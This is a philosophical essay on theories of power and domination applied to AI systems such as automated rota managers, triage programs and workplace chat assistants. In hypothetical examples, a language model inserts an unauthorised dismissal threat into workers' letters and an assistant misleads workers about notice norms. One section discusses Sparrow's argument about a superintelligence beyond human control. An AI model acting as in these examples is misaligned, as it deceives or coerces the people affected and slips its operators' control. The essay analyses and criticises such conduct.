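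Dependence is the basis of his theory. B depends on A more the more B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and less the more easily B can reach those goals some other way. Emerson then equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)
P(B over A) = D(A on B)

So the system has less power over a warehouse worker with a job offer from the shop next door than over a colleague with no other prospects, even though both get the same message on their phones. Power in Emerson's sense is still a capacity, which shows only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse, but A can gain or lose it through a change in B's life. *Redefining power in social psychology* reports that the dominant definition in that field is a similar one, asymmetric control over valued resources, and argues that it is too narrow.

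Two parties' power over each other doesn't cancel out when it is equal. Hobbes wrote in 1640 that equal powers, when opposed, destroy each other. Emerson disagreed, and compared two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, who committed a notorious murder together in 1924. Both relationships might be perfectly balanced, but Leopold and Loeb could each get the other to do far more than the friends could.

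Emerson finds exactly four ways to even out an unbalanced relationship. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger party provides, or find it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger party care more about what the weaker party offers in return, for instance by conferring status, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. A worker who no longer minds the system's demands has not changed the balance, because she is still exposed to the next demand.

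Workers can try all four on an employer. They can live on less, look for other jobs, make themselves more valuable to her, or form a union so that she cannot staff the night shift without them. But it is hard to see how the last two would work on the software. If it has no goals, an empty warehouse doesn't matter to it, and it doesn't depend on the workers. By Emerson's second equation, they would then have no power over it, while it would keep all its power over them. This seems a good reason to treat the employer as A instead, at least as long as a strike that hurts her can change what the system does. If nobody could change what it did, the one-sided result would no longer look like a mistake in the analysis.

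### Whose cooperation the power needs

Dependence usually involves more than two parties. In *The Forms of Power* (1990), the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg used the example of a teacher's grades. A bad grade matters to a student mainly because universities, employers and parents treat it as a reason to refuse her things she wants. Wartenberg called third parties' readiness to support someone's power in this way a *social alignment*. (In AI research, "alignment" instead means making a system's goals fit what people want.) Menge's boss also relies on a social alignment, because he needs the personnel department and the guard to enforce a dismissal.

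An automated manager needs the same cooperation. When it cuts a worker's hours, somebody or something has to pay him less, and the supervisor has to turn him away if he shows up for his old shift. These third parties are aligned with the employer, and the system benefits from that alignment only while she wants it to. They would almost certainly ignore the system if she told them to, but if the system sent them a message telling them to ignore her, they would report a fault to the vendor.

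Credit scores are a harder case. Suppose a company sells an AI-generated score for prospective tenants, and thousands of landlords turn away anyone who scores below 600. No employer or government told them to; each landlord uses the score because it seems to work or because insurers ask for it. The company can change the formula, but it cannot order a landlord to reject anyone, and the landlords would keep using the scores if the company changed hands. These third parties have aligned themselves with a system's output rather than with any person's orders. This does not show that the score has power of its own, but if it is passing on someone else's power, it is no longer obvious whose.

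Automation also changes what alignment consists of. A payroll clerk can question an order or deliberately lose it, but a payroll program just carries it out. As programs replace people among the third parties, the power depends less on people's day-to-day willingness to cooperate and more on the few people who can change the programs' settings.

Past use of power can keep an alignment going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) takes from Wartenberg the idea that exercising power may "condition" a relationship for a long time afterwards. A worker who has seen the boss fire other people will do as he is told even if nobody threatens him. Workers at this warehouse may likewise obey the automated manager because it has cut hours at another site, even if it has never done so here.

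### Whether power over people reduces to power to bring things about

Weber and Dahl define power as power over others. A rival tradition defines it as power to bring about outcomes, and Abizadeh points out that Hobbes belongs to both traditions. In 1640 Hobbes called power the excess of one man's power above another's, and in *Leviathan* (1651) he called it a person's means to obtain some future good.

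Abizadeh sides with the later Hobbes, and thinks that many theorists reduce social power to power over others because they confuse it with power to overcome resistance. Someone can have either of these powers without the other. A conductor has power over eighty musicians who are delighted to follow her. A runner who wins a race gets the medal despite the efforts of seven rivals, but he doesn't control what any of them does. Abizadeh says that when people get their way with the help of others, the help can come through joint intentional action or through coordination, which may or may not be strategic. Video recommendation may be a case of help without strategy. The recommender can predict what the next viewer will watch only because millions of earlier viewers clicked on videos, with no thought of helping it.

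Pamela Pansardi rejects the choice between the two traditions. In a passage from *Conversation analysis and power*, she holds that "power to" and "power over" refer to "the same social facts", since people get outcomes in society by changing other people's incentives. The employer's power to staff the night shift does look like the same fact as her power over the workers. Pansardi's claim fits less well when people help without any new incentive, as the viewers did.

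Abizadeh's own definition has four places. An agent's social power is its capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. The set of helpers or of resisters may be empty. One can fill the places for the warehouse in two ways:

| Place | If the system holds the power | If the employer holds it |
|---|---|---|
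| Agent | The automated manager | The employer |
| Outcome | Listed workers turn up | The warehouse runs all night at a cost she accepts |
| Helpers | Payroll staff, the supervisor, the vendor's engineers | The same people, and the system if it is an agent |
| Resisters | Workers who would rather stay at home | Those workers, and perhaps the labour authority |

Both columns make sense, and they are compatible because they concern different outcomes. But the first column assumes that the system is an agent. If it isn't, it can't be a helper in the second column either, and is instead part of the employer's equipment. The definition shows where agency matters but doesn't settle whether the system is an agent.

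Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition makes all of an agent's power social. That might follow if the sets of helpers and resisters can both be empty, since a hermit who can light a fire without help or resistance would then have social power. Kolodny replaces the resisters with *patients*, the people whom the outcome affects, whether or not they resist. On his version, an agent has social power if it can bring something about with the help of some people and thereby affect others.

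Kolodny's version looks like an improvement for AI systems. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects in the first round may never learn that the program exists, in which case she cannot resist it. Abizadeh's formula would then have no place for her unless it counted what she would have done had she known, but she is plainly one of Kolodny's patients. However, Kolodny still requires the party that holds power to be an agent.

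### A master who need not interfere

In ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master might spend his days much as he liked, but only because the master let him. Republican philosophers, who take their name from the Roman republic, call the master's power over him *domination*. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that a person suffers domination in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire staff for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff have latitude but not liberty, because they are speaking with the employer's permission.

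Domination does not always require one party to be stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless place, either of whom can kill the other by drawing first. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. Emerson similarly thought that balanced power is still power. Other philosophers reply to Schmidt that the complaint about domination is fundamentally about unequal status.

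On the standard republican view, domination requires an agent, meaning something that can act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Bad weather may ruin a farmer, but it dominates him only in a metaphorical sense. Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett reject some theorists' view that social structures can dominate without a dominator. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". Pettit adds that the master must know about the power, because someone who has the material resources to interfere but doesn't realize it is, strictly speaking, unable to.

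### The pets of a superintelligence

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people in almost every field. His title is a reply to researchers who hope to make such a system safe by ensuring it cares about human welfare. He cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets, and replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind.

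Sparrow assumes, as much of the literature on superintelligence does, that such a system could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. In that case, only its own wishes would stop it from harming people. But republican freedom has to be able to survive a change of mind by the powerful. People living under a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree even if it never interfered with them. Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect seriously has strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

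He considers an AI that consults people and then does what they ask, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. This would help only if people could restrain the AI when it stopped doing what they asked. By assumption they can't, whereas citizens of a republic can overthrow the government as a last resort.

The common objection that republican theories make every gentle giant a tyrant, because he could beat up his neighbors, has little force here. Republicans can reply that the law would punish him if he did, which gives his neighbors some protection that does not depend on his good nature. People would have no such protection from Sparrow's superintelligence, because nobody could punish it.

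Sparrow's argument seems to require that the AI be an agent. Suppose a system were just as powerful and just as impossible to stop, but had no wants and only ran through a calculation. The people under it might be in as much danger as before, like villagers below a cracked dam, but they would have no master because there would be no will for them to depend on. If its makers could instead switch it off at will, the complaint of domination would be against the makers.

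Sparrow is most troubled by the case of an AI that could never want to harm anyone. He thinks people would remain dominated if its makers guaranteed only that it never will want to, because it could still harm them if it did. Freedom would require that the AI be unable to want to, and Sparrow is unsure whether something with such limits built in would be an agent. That doubt seems overstated, since a man who cannot bring himself to hurt a dog is still an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit himself accepts that an inner obstacle can reduce domination if it disables someone as a deep-seated neurosis does, but not that good intentions can. So it matters whether training gives an AI something like a kind character or something like a phobia of harming people. Sparrow also distrusts built-in limits because he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence,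 and because fixed motives might embody a mistaken idea of what people need.

Sparrow also compares our position beneath such a machine to the low rank of a pet. Whether a machine can outrank people in this way depends on the theory. In a 2023 book that Pettit discusses, Kolodny argues that people chiefly object to *subordination*, or standing below someone in a social hierarchy, and that only individual, natural persons can stand in that relation. On his account, a superintelligence could not subordinate anyone, though he accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in its own right.

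### Hospitals, banks and courts

Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, applies the republican argument to AI systems already used in healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. People need these services to exercise their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living as an equal in their society. Someone who does not get the medical treatment she needs, for instance, may be unable to take a job. As these services come to run on AI, people depend on systems they cannot hold to account. Maas concludes that these systems have arbitrary power over every citizen of a modern digital society, including people they have treated well so far.

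Maas considers two familiar remedies inadequate. Making the systems explainable is necessary but not enough, because a dictator who explains when and why he will interfere is still a dictator. Inviting the public to help design the systems achieves little if developers can ignore the public's input. Citizens need what Maas calls "participation teeth", legal rights that force developers and deployers to take their input into account.

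Maas identifies the dominating party in several ways. In the paper's abstract, Maas places the domination "between the AI and the person subjected to the AI". In the body of the paper, the power relation is between people and AI systems "including their developers and deployers". In the doctoral thesis *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas describes developers dominating a system's end-users.

The thesis has the wording that is easiest to defend. Unlike Sparrow's argument, Maas's loses little if a hospital or a software company holds the power instead of the AI. Patients still depend on decisions they cannot contest, and the remedy of giving citizens legal rights against developers and deployers makes more sense if those are the parties with the power.

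But this account has trouble with Maas's argument that AI systems are opaque, so that it may be impossible to say whose decision led to a harmful result. Suppose a hospital's triage program puts patients with a rare blood disorder at the back of the queue because of a quirk in its training data, and nobody at the hospital or the vendor has noticed. The hospital knows it can change the threshold for urgent care at will, so it has a power over patients that meets Pettit's conditions. But it doesn't know the program is holding these patients back, so it hasn't chosen to make them wait. They can complain of negligence and of having no way to challenge the result. To say that somebody was exercising such power over them by making them wait, we would have to find an agent that knew what it was doing, and the only candidate left is the program.

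## Power as something that exists only in its exercise

The hospital with the triage program can change its threshold for urgent care at any time, and Pettit would count this as power over patients even if the threshold never changes. Other theorists think power exists only while somebody is exercising it, so they would say the hospital has no power over anyone until it acts. Morriss calls this view the exercise fallacy. Its defenders think capacity theorists have invented something that doesn't exist, and the dispute is at least 2,300 years old.

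### The builder at lunch

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle reports that the Megarians thought a thing can act only when it is acting, so that a man who isn't building cannot build. The Megarians were a circle of philosophers around Euclid of Megara (not the geometer), a companion of Socrates. Aristotle thought their view absurd and gave several reasons.

To be a builder is to be able to build, so if the Megarians are right, a builder who puts down his trowel for lunch stops being a builder and becomes one again when he picks it up. But people acquire such an art by learning it, and lose it through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. None of this happened over lunch, so it is unclear how he lost the art or got it back. By the same reasoning, a woman with good eyes would go blind whenever she shut them. A man who is sitting down would be unable to stand, so he never would, and in general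 nothing could ever change.

The last argument is weaker than the other two. Chame (2022), in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3*, points out that Aristotle uses one Greek word for both "incapable" and "impossible", and that his conclusion follows only if he treats the two meanings as one. A Megarian could say that the sitter lacks the capacity to stand now and will acquire it when he stands. The argument about the builder is harder to answer. He resumes work right after his meal, while a passer-by who picks up the trowel does the work badly, so something about the builder must have lasted through the meal.

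The Megarians may not have held the view as a serious theory. Chame thinks they probably devised it to attack Aristotle's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it, because its wording includes a verb related to a technical term that Aristotle coined.

### Actions upon actions

The French philosopher Michel Foucault gave the view its best-known modern form in *Subject and Power* (1982), where he wrote that "power exists only when it is put into action". This sounds like the Megarians, but he was talking only about power over people, which he saw as a relation in which some people act on the actions of others. He used the separate name "capacity" for the ability to modify, use, consume or destroy things, which comes from the body's aptitudes or from tools. The builder's skill is a capacity in this sense, and nothing in Foucault's essay implies that the builder loses it when he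 stops building.

Foucault reached this position by asking what happens when someone is said to exert power over someone else. He didn't start with what power is and where it comes from, because that suggests there is one thing to find. His answer was that one person's action modifies another's. To govern people, in his broad sense, is to "structure the possible field of action of others". A teacher who arranges the desks, sets the timetable and hands out marks is governing a class, even if she never raises her voice.

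Under this definition, power is exercised only over people who continue to act and are free to respond in more than one way. Violence that works directly on a body meets neither condition. Foucault therefore held that a slave in chains is under physical constraint and not in a power relation.

A program that recommends, ranks or warns is a better candidate for exercising power in Foucault's sense than one that controls a door, because such power acts on people who can still respond in more than one way. When the automated manager puts workers on the night shift, 10 in 100 stay at home, so the workers can still refuse. If the same system locked the gates so that nobody could leave before dawn, it would be doing something closer to chaining them.

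However, Foucault probably would not have accepted that a program can exercise power. He wrote that we can speak of structures or mechanisms of power only if we suppose that "certain persons exercise power over others". On that wording, the automated manager is a mechanism through which some person exercises power. His definition of power as an action upon actions, taken alone, would include the system if assigning a shift counts as an action, but Foucault did not say what makes something an action. The definition more clearly implies that the employer has no power over the system unless it is a free subject. Otherwise, she has only a capacity to use and alter it, as she does with a forklift.

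Foucault's position has trouble with power that works while nobody does anything. Lukes describes one of Foucault's favourite examples, the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates could be watched at any time. The belief that somebody is watching is enough to keep them in order. If the guards go home and the inmates keep behaving, a capacity theorist can say that the inmates are responding to what the guards could do. Foucault would need to find an action, most likely the building of the tower or the daily routine that keeps the belief alive. He did allow that power, though it exists only in action, draws on a field of possibilities and on permanent structures. His disagreement with the capacity theorist is therefore partly about which of the same facts to call "power".

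### How a command gets carried out

The sociologist Bruno Latour was less willing to accept that anything lasting lies behind the exercise of power, and he proposed abandoning the word "power" altogether. *The power of associations* (Latour, 1986) begins from the paradox that nothing happens when people simply *have* power, but when they exert it, others perform the action. When a general orders an advance, for example, the soldiers carry it out.

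Bruno Latour's "The Powers of Association" compares two explanations of why an order succeeds. In the *diffusion* model, the order has a force of its own and keeps moving until something stops it. In the *translation* model, it moves only because each person in the chain takes it up and adapts it to their own plans. Suppose a regional director tells a depot to cut overtime. The depot manager cancels the Sunday deliveries, which she had wanted to drop anyway. The supervisor applies the cut to everyone except two friends. A driver who loses his Sundays takes a second job and stops volunteering for nights. In the translation model, saying that the director had the power to cut overtime describes this outcome but doesn't explain it, because the director would have had no such power if the manager had ignored the order.

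If power exists only while it is being exercised, how does anyone stay powerful for long? Latour's later answer was that people enlist things. Baboons have little besides their social skills, so they must keep repairing their relations with one another, whereas humans also have locks, contracts and fences. A shepherd and her dog can go home because barbed wire keeps the sheep in the field. To a capacity theorist, the shepherd seems to keep her power overnight without using it. For Latour, the fence acts all night, and he counts it as an actor because it affects what the sheep do, whether or not it has intentions.

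Graham Harman, a philosopher who admires Latour, thinks this view attributes too little to actors. In *Prince of Networks*, Harman (2009) reads Latour as holding that an actor contains no future states waiting to unfold, so any change takes the work of further actors. *The Surplus of Objects* (Carrigan, 2017) quotes Harman's complaint that actor-network theory, which Latour helped to found, "allows objects no surplus of reality beyond whatever they modify". Harman asks how anything could ever do something different without such a surplus.

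The complaint is close to Aristotle's. If two language models sit idle on identical servers, and only one was trained on French, Latour could correctly say that neither will do anything until someone connects it to a user and a question. But if someone connects both in the same way, only one will answer in French, so they must have differed while idle. Foucault can call this a difference in capacity, but it is less clear how Latour can describe it.

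### Is a trained model an intermediary or a mediator?

Latour later named two kinds of link in such a chain. An *intermediary* passes on meaning or force without changing it, so knowing its input is enough to predict its output. A *mediator* transforms what it carries, so its input is never a good guide to its output. In the 2000s, he gave a properly functioning computer, however complicated inside, as an example of an intermediary and an ordinary conversation as an example of a mediator.

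A payroll program still fits his description, but a trained language model mostly doesn't. Engineers choose its data and write the program that trains it, but nobody writes the sentences it later produces. The model is still a computer only following its code, and with the randomness switched off it will usually give the same reply to the same prompt, but that doesn't make it an intermediary. Asking a calculator for 17 × 23 already fixes the right answer, whereas thousands of different letters would satisfy a request for a polite reminder. The only practical way to find out which one the model will write is to run it.

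Suppose an employer asks a model to write to 40 workers who missed a shift, reminding them to ring in when they are ill. The model does so, but in one letter it adds that a second absence may lead to dismissal. This is not company policy, and the worker who receives the letter comes in with flu. Here the model was a mediator. If the employer had instead asked it to paste the company's policy into 40 emails, and it had done so, it would have been an intermediary. Latour expected things to switch between these roles. By his account, a computer can become a mediator when it breaks down, and a panel of distinguished experts becomes an intermediary when it rubber-stamps a decision others have made.

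So the transmission view may be true of the policy emails but false of the letter about dismissal. The employer had threatened nobody, so the model supplied the threat itself rather than passing on one of hers. But the threat worked only because the worker knew the employer could dismiss people.

Many kinds of things can be mediators, though. Latour was willing to count the feel and shine of silk as mediators if they help create the social difference between people who wear silk and people who wear nylon. Calling a model a mediator means that it contributed something of its own to what happened, but it might still have no more agency than a fabric.

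### Facebook without powerful algorithms

In *If... Then* (2018), the media scholar Taina Bucher applies Foucault's account to software. She says early on that "this book is not going to argue that algorithms have power". She grants in the next sentence that algorithms are powerful, but argues that nobody can find out how by looking only at the coded instructions. She takes from Foucault the idea that power is exercised, relational and productive. Power is productive in that it brings about new ways of acting and knowing as well as preventing old ones.

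Facebook's birthday reminder is a simple example of productive power. It suggests a friendly act, which many users perform, and brings them back to the site without forbidding anything. A less benign example came up while Bucher was arranging a Christmas dinner on Facebook. One friend, who had seen a photo Bucher posted, asked about a concert. Another wondered why she had never seen the photo, since she checked her feed all the time.

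Whether the second friend saw the photo depended on Facebook and its users as well as on the algorithm. The ranking draws on what users do, since Facebook treats each comment and "like" as a possible story for somebody's feed and measures how active each friendship is. The company profits when people come back, and it designed the ranking with this in mind. Bucher took part by posting the photo on Facebook instead of sending it to her friends. If the second friend had clicked on more of Bucher's posts the previous month, the same code might have put the photo at the top of her feed.

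People's beliefs about algorithms can also be a source of power. Beer (2017), in *The Social Power of Algorithms*, distinguishes the power of algorithms from the power of the *notion* of an algorithm, which people can use to make a decision look objective. A warehouse supervisor who draws up the rota by hand and tells the staff that "the system" did it may get fewer complaints, even though there is no algorithm whose code could contain that power.

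None of this requires giving up the capacity view. McKitrick could say that the ranking software has an extrinsic power, which depends on users' clicks as a key's power depends on the lock. But Bucher's examples show that an investigator who reads only the code will miss much of what matters.

### What the New Haven study could see

Researchers have a practical reason to focus on the exercise of power. They can observe one person giving an order and another obeying it, but not an unused capacity.

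Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, published in 1961, shows how this approach can make a claim about power testable. Some writers believed that a small elite ran American cities. Dahl and his colleagues reasoned that if New Haven had such an elite, its preferences should regularly prevail when people disagreed about important decisions. So they looked at key issues on which there was open conflict and asked who got their way. As Lukes summarises the result, different groups prevailed on different issues, and the researchers concluded that there was no power elite.

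Using the method doesn't require believing that power exists only in its exercise, since a capacity theorist such as Lukes can also treat a win as evidence of power. Observing only uses of power is a poor reason to conclude that power is nothing more than its uses. We can't observe fragility directly either, but we see some glasses break and infer that similar unbroken ones are fragile too.

The argument is weaker still for AI systems, because engineers can copy a model and test the copy in situations that have never arisen, whereas nobody could rerun the politics of New Haven with a different mayor. These tests provide evidence about the model's unused capacities, as long as the copy behaves in tests as the original does in use.

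Bachrach and Baratz objected that Dahl had looked only at issues on which people were openly fighting. Powerful people can also control which issues come up for a decision. They may censor a complaint or arrange the procedures so that it never gets a hearing, and then there is no vote for a researcher to record. A defender of the exercise view can accept this objection, because it is about where Dahl looked, and keeping an issue off the agenda is also something people do.

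Bachrach and Baratz's account still required a grievance that someone was suppressing. Lukes argued that the most effective use of power may be to stop people from having the grievance at all, by shaping what they believe and want. The powerful can do this without intending to. Sometimes they do not need to act, because people anticipate how the powerful would react and censor themselves.

Lukes's claim is hard to test, since contented people and people whose wishes others have shaped may behave alike. He discusses two complications. The anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and prisoners, and argued that they only pretend to consent in public, while voicing dissent in private and in religious ritual. The philosopher Jon Elster described *adaptive preferences*, which people form by limiting their desires to what seems feasible, and which may arise without any influence from the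 powerful.

### Auditing an assistant by its logs

Someone who audits an AI system by reading its logs is in Dahl's position. Suppose the warehouse gives its staff a chat assistant that answers questions about pay and can settle small disputes. Suppose also that one month's logs contain 60 overtime disputes, of which the assistant settled 31 for the worker and 29 for the employer. An auditor who checks which side prevailed will conclude that neither dominates.

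Suppose the assistant accepts complaints only under headings that the employer chose, and none covers night shifts. Workers with a complaint about nights close the chat window or never open it. This is Bachrach and Baratz's objection. Conversation logs alone would not be enough to answer it, but the auditor could also examine how the employer set up the headings.

Suppose also that for a year the assistant has told anyone who asked that two hours' notice of a shift is normal in the industry, which is false, and that many workers no longer mind short notice. The logs contain all these replies, but each looks harmless, and the logs don't record the effect on what workers want. To find that effect, the auditor would have to compare these workers with similar workers who never used the assistant, or interview workers before and after they start using it. Scott's work suggests holding those interviews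 well away from the employer.

Finally, suppose some workers never ask the assistant about joining a union because they think it reports them to their manager. Nobody has threatened them, and the assistant might have answered helpfully. Even complete logs would not show that they had avoided the question. This is the hardest case for the exercise view, because the workers are responding to what they think someone *could* do.

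An auditor also can't tell from logs alone why an action is missing. If an ordering agent has made no payment above £50,000 all year, it may have been unable to make one or may never have needed to. The auditor can find out by checking the agent's permissions or trying a larger payment in a test account.

### Who took part, and how

If power exists only in its exercise, then it consists of events, and events don't have holders. A traffic jam, for example, has participants and causes but no holder. The question of who holds power then becomes a question of who took part in its exercise and how.

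An account of how power was exercised over a single night shift might begin with the employer, who set a staffing target on Monday. Software turned the target into a list of names, using a rule that someone at the vendor had written. The supervisor read the list and didn't change it. When her phone buzzed, one worker remembered that a payroll program had cut a colleague's pay the month before. She also took part in the exercise of power by deciding to go in.

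This view is useful for thinking about AI systems because it lets us describe the software's part in events before settling whether the software wants anything. It also draws attention to details that the word "holder" tends to obscure, such as whether the supervisor read the list or just clicked past it, and whether the software followed the target or departed from it. An inquiry into the worker who came in with flu would need these kinds of facts.

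The exercise view can list who took part, but it gives no way to compare how large their parts were. It is also less useful before the event, when a worker thinking of refusing a shift has to ask about capacities, whatever they are called.

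## Power as a feature of social structures and of positions within them

A worker who is thinking of refusing a night shift also has to consider that her rent is due soon. Every warehouse in town uses the same rota software, and a refusal goes on a record that all the employers read. The landlord, the other employers and the people who drafted the employment law have mostly never met, and few of them wish her harm, but together they leave her little choice. Some theorists conclude that power can lie in an arrangement like this as well as in the people who act within it.

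### Roles, rules and expectations

A social structure is a lasting pattern of roles, rules, incentives and expectations that shapes what happens to people. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2020) includes informal customs as well as laws in social structures. People's expectations of one another, including those of the third parties whose support Wartenberg called a social alignment, keep the pattern stable.

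People absorb structures in more than one way. According to Hayward, in *On structural power*, some norms set up incentives that people come to feel as their own motives, as a punctuality bonus does. Other norms give people practical know-how that they learn with their bodies. A warehouse picker uses this know-how when she turns down the next aisle before reading her scanner.

Structures also create the positions that people fill. *Power in International Politics* (Barnett and Duvall, 2005) distinguishes one actor's control over another from the social relations that make them the kinds of actors they are. For instance, the spread of sovereignty beyond the West gave decolonised states the authority to speak for themselves. Likewise, someone who is good at giving orders can be a shift manager only within an organisation that has that position.

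### Three ideas under one name

Writers use "structural power" for different things, which Abizadeh separates:

- *Structure power* is the power of a structure itself. If the town's labour market pushes people into night work, that would be an example.
- *Structural power* is the power an agent has through its position in a structure, such as the shift manager's.
- *Structuring power* is the power to create or change structures, which a legislature uses when it rewrites employment law.

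He warns that the second idea can become too broad to be useful. Even the power to lift a boulder depends on a structure, since other people have to accept that the boulder is yours to lift. So he reserves "structural power" for power that comes from an agent's position and works without the agent doing anything.

### Whether a housing market can have power

The political theorist Clarissa Hayward defends the idea that power is a feature of social structures against Lukes in Hayward and Lukes (2012), *Nobody to Shoot?*. Their example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and black residents of older American cities. Lukes looks for people who could have made a difference, such as landlords who discriminate and officials who use zoning to keep out apartment blocks, and says they are powerful because they are responsible.

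Hayward replies that much of the shortage was not the work of any such person. In the twentieth century, factories closed or moved away and middle-class white families left for the suburbs. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South. Most people would not blame a family for moving, and nobody coordinated the moves. Yet the result had social causes, and people could have changed it, for example by changing the laws that let a suburb spend its taxes only on its own residents. Even the official who zones out apartment blocks is under pressure to compete with neighbouring towns for wealthy residents, and the people who would rent those apartments cannot vote her out because they don't live in her town.

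Hayward thinks that a search for culprits misses much of what limits people's freedom. She draws on Iris Young's idea of shared political responsibility. Young argues that people who contribute to an unjust outcome may not be at fault, but they ought to join with others to change the processes that produce it.

Lukes thinks people can fight these constraints without calling them power. He also fears that calling structures powerful helps powerful people to "blame the system". When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defense secretary said that under the constitution the first responders were state and local officials. Michigan's governor asked a sheriff there to wait for a formal request before sending help, but the sheriff refused. His refusal suggests that officials were less constrained by the rules than they said.

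Lukes and Hayward both accept that structures constrain people and that people can change them, so part of their dispute is about how to use the word "power". Lukes's usage seems safer for AI systems, because "the system decided" is already a convenient excuse for employers. But Hayward's point holds under either usage. If one warehouse dropped its rota software and all its competitors kept theirs, its workers might gain very little.

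### Domination by institutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a challenge to the republican view that only agents can dominate, made by the "labor republicans", who were critics of industrial capitalism. One of them wrote that "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". Someone who is still looking for work has no boss, so no particular person dominates her. But if she has no other way to live, she is not free to do without a boss, and it is hard to explain that lack of freedom as domination by any particular boss.

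Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further and holds that institutions are what dominate. For him, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. On the standard republican reply, which Hasan calls the *facilitation view*, laws, norms and ideologies make it possible for some people to dominate others but do not dominate anyone themselves. Hasan objects that this leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder and a robber in an alley, since each can force a person to do as he says, and whether he relies on the law or a gun becomes a mere detail.

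Gädeke uses the example of a robber to draw the line differently. A man with a gun in a park could shoot anyone there. If the society punishes robbery, she thinks he endangers the people in the park without dominating them, because his power is *opportunistic* and disappears when the police arrive. In a society that tolerates attacks on women, his power over them is *robust*, because he will get away with an attack even if witnesses or police are present. He then dominates the women he has noticed. Those he hasn't noticed suffer what Gädeke calls *systemic domination*, as does a woman who arranges her whole life to avoid men, because norms she has no say in still determine her standing. Pettit would say that such a woman is only at risk of domination. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, argues that some of Kolodny's objections to republicanism lose their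 force if domination is structural in Gädeke's sense.

Her distinction applies well to software. A hacker who breaks into the rota system for one night can cut everyone's hours, but the cuts will not last past the next morning. The employer's own program has robust power if its cuts stand no matter who is on duty or who complains.

However, Gädeke does not think a system has power over and above the people acting within it. Systemic domination comes from countless people who keep the norms going day by day, most of whom dominate nobody in particular. This puts her somewhere between Hasan and the facilitation view. It also limits how far her account applies to AI, because she sets aside any being so powerful that it would need no one's support, and Sparrow's superintelligence would be such a being.

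### The greengrocer's sign

In a passage that Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote in *Power and Luck*, the Czech writer and dissident Václav Havel describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the World, Unite!" Havel explains that the grocer puts it up to avoid trouble and does not expect it to persuade anyone. Together with thousands of other signs, it reminds passersby what the regime expects of them and what their neighbours are doing in response.

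The grocer is subject to the regime's power and also extends it. Structural theorists say the system itself dominates him and his customers, and that he transmits its power. Republican theorists reply that the people running the regime use the system to dominate the grocer and his customers. The example fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

But Havel thought the grocer was more than a conduit, because he could take the sign down. The essay urged people like him to stop going along with such rituals, and Lukes and Haglund count such a refusal as an assertion of power. So someone who passes on another's power can still have a small power of their own, which is to stop passing it on. The press that printed the sign had no such power. A language model that drafts slogans for a ministry may fall between the press and the grocer, since it can turn a request down, though perhaps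 only because its developer trained it to.

### The godfather who says nothing

The grocer does what he thinks the regime wants without needing an order. Abizadeh looks at the same kind of relationship from the side of the person whose wishes are carried out. In his main example, a police officer is building a case against a mafia godfather, who doesn't know about it. The godfather's men know what he would want, and they kill the officer without telling the godfather. They would try to bring about whatever he came to want.

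Abizadeh thinks the killing came about through the godfather's power, even though the godfather did nothing. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*, the capacity to get what one wants without acting on purpose to get it. He counts it as structural power, in his narrow sense, when it depends on the holder's position in a social structure.

Abizadeh uses three variations on the case to answer the objection that the men simply fear what the godfather would do if they failed him, so his power is an ordinary capacity to punish that he isn't using. Fear explains the men's service only in the first, where the godfather is *vengeful*, and even he would get the same service if he had lost the ability to punish and his men hadn't noticed. A *figurehead* godfather cannot punish anyone, and everyone knows it. His men serve him because a gang surrounded by rivals needs some way to coordinate, and if he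 fell they would fall with him. An *old* godfather is bedridden and has no rivals left, but his men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine doing anything else.

He also describes a society in which people are unusually attentive to the wishes of anyone with light skin. A darker-skinned man buys lightening cream and people begin to treat him as he would like, but he has to spend money and effort to get treatment that light-skinned people get without doing anything.

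### Power or luck

The political scientist Brian Barry would call much of this luck. As Lukes and Haglund explain, Barry defined *luck* as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and *decisiveness* as the increase in that probability if you try. In the warehouse example, if the employer wants a given worker in at night and does nothing, her chance of getting that worker is 0.20, which is her luck. Putting the worker on the list raises the chance to 0.90, and the increase of 0.70 is her decisiveness. For Barry, power is decisiveness against a wide range of opposition. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

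Keith Dowding added that luck can be *systematic*: some positions in society bring people what they want without any effort. For example, politicians who need to win the next election avoid frightening investors, so capitalists seldom have to intervene. Dowding counts people in such positions as powerful only if they can respond when someone challenges their interests. Otherwise, they are just lucky. He also warned against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that wherever people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them.

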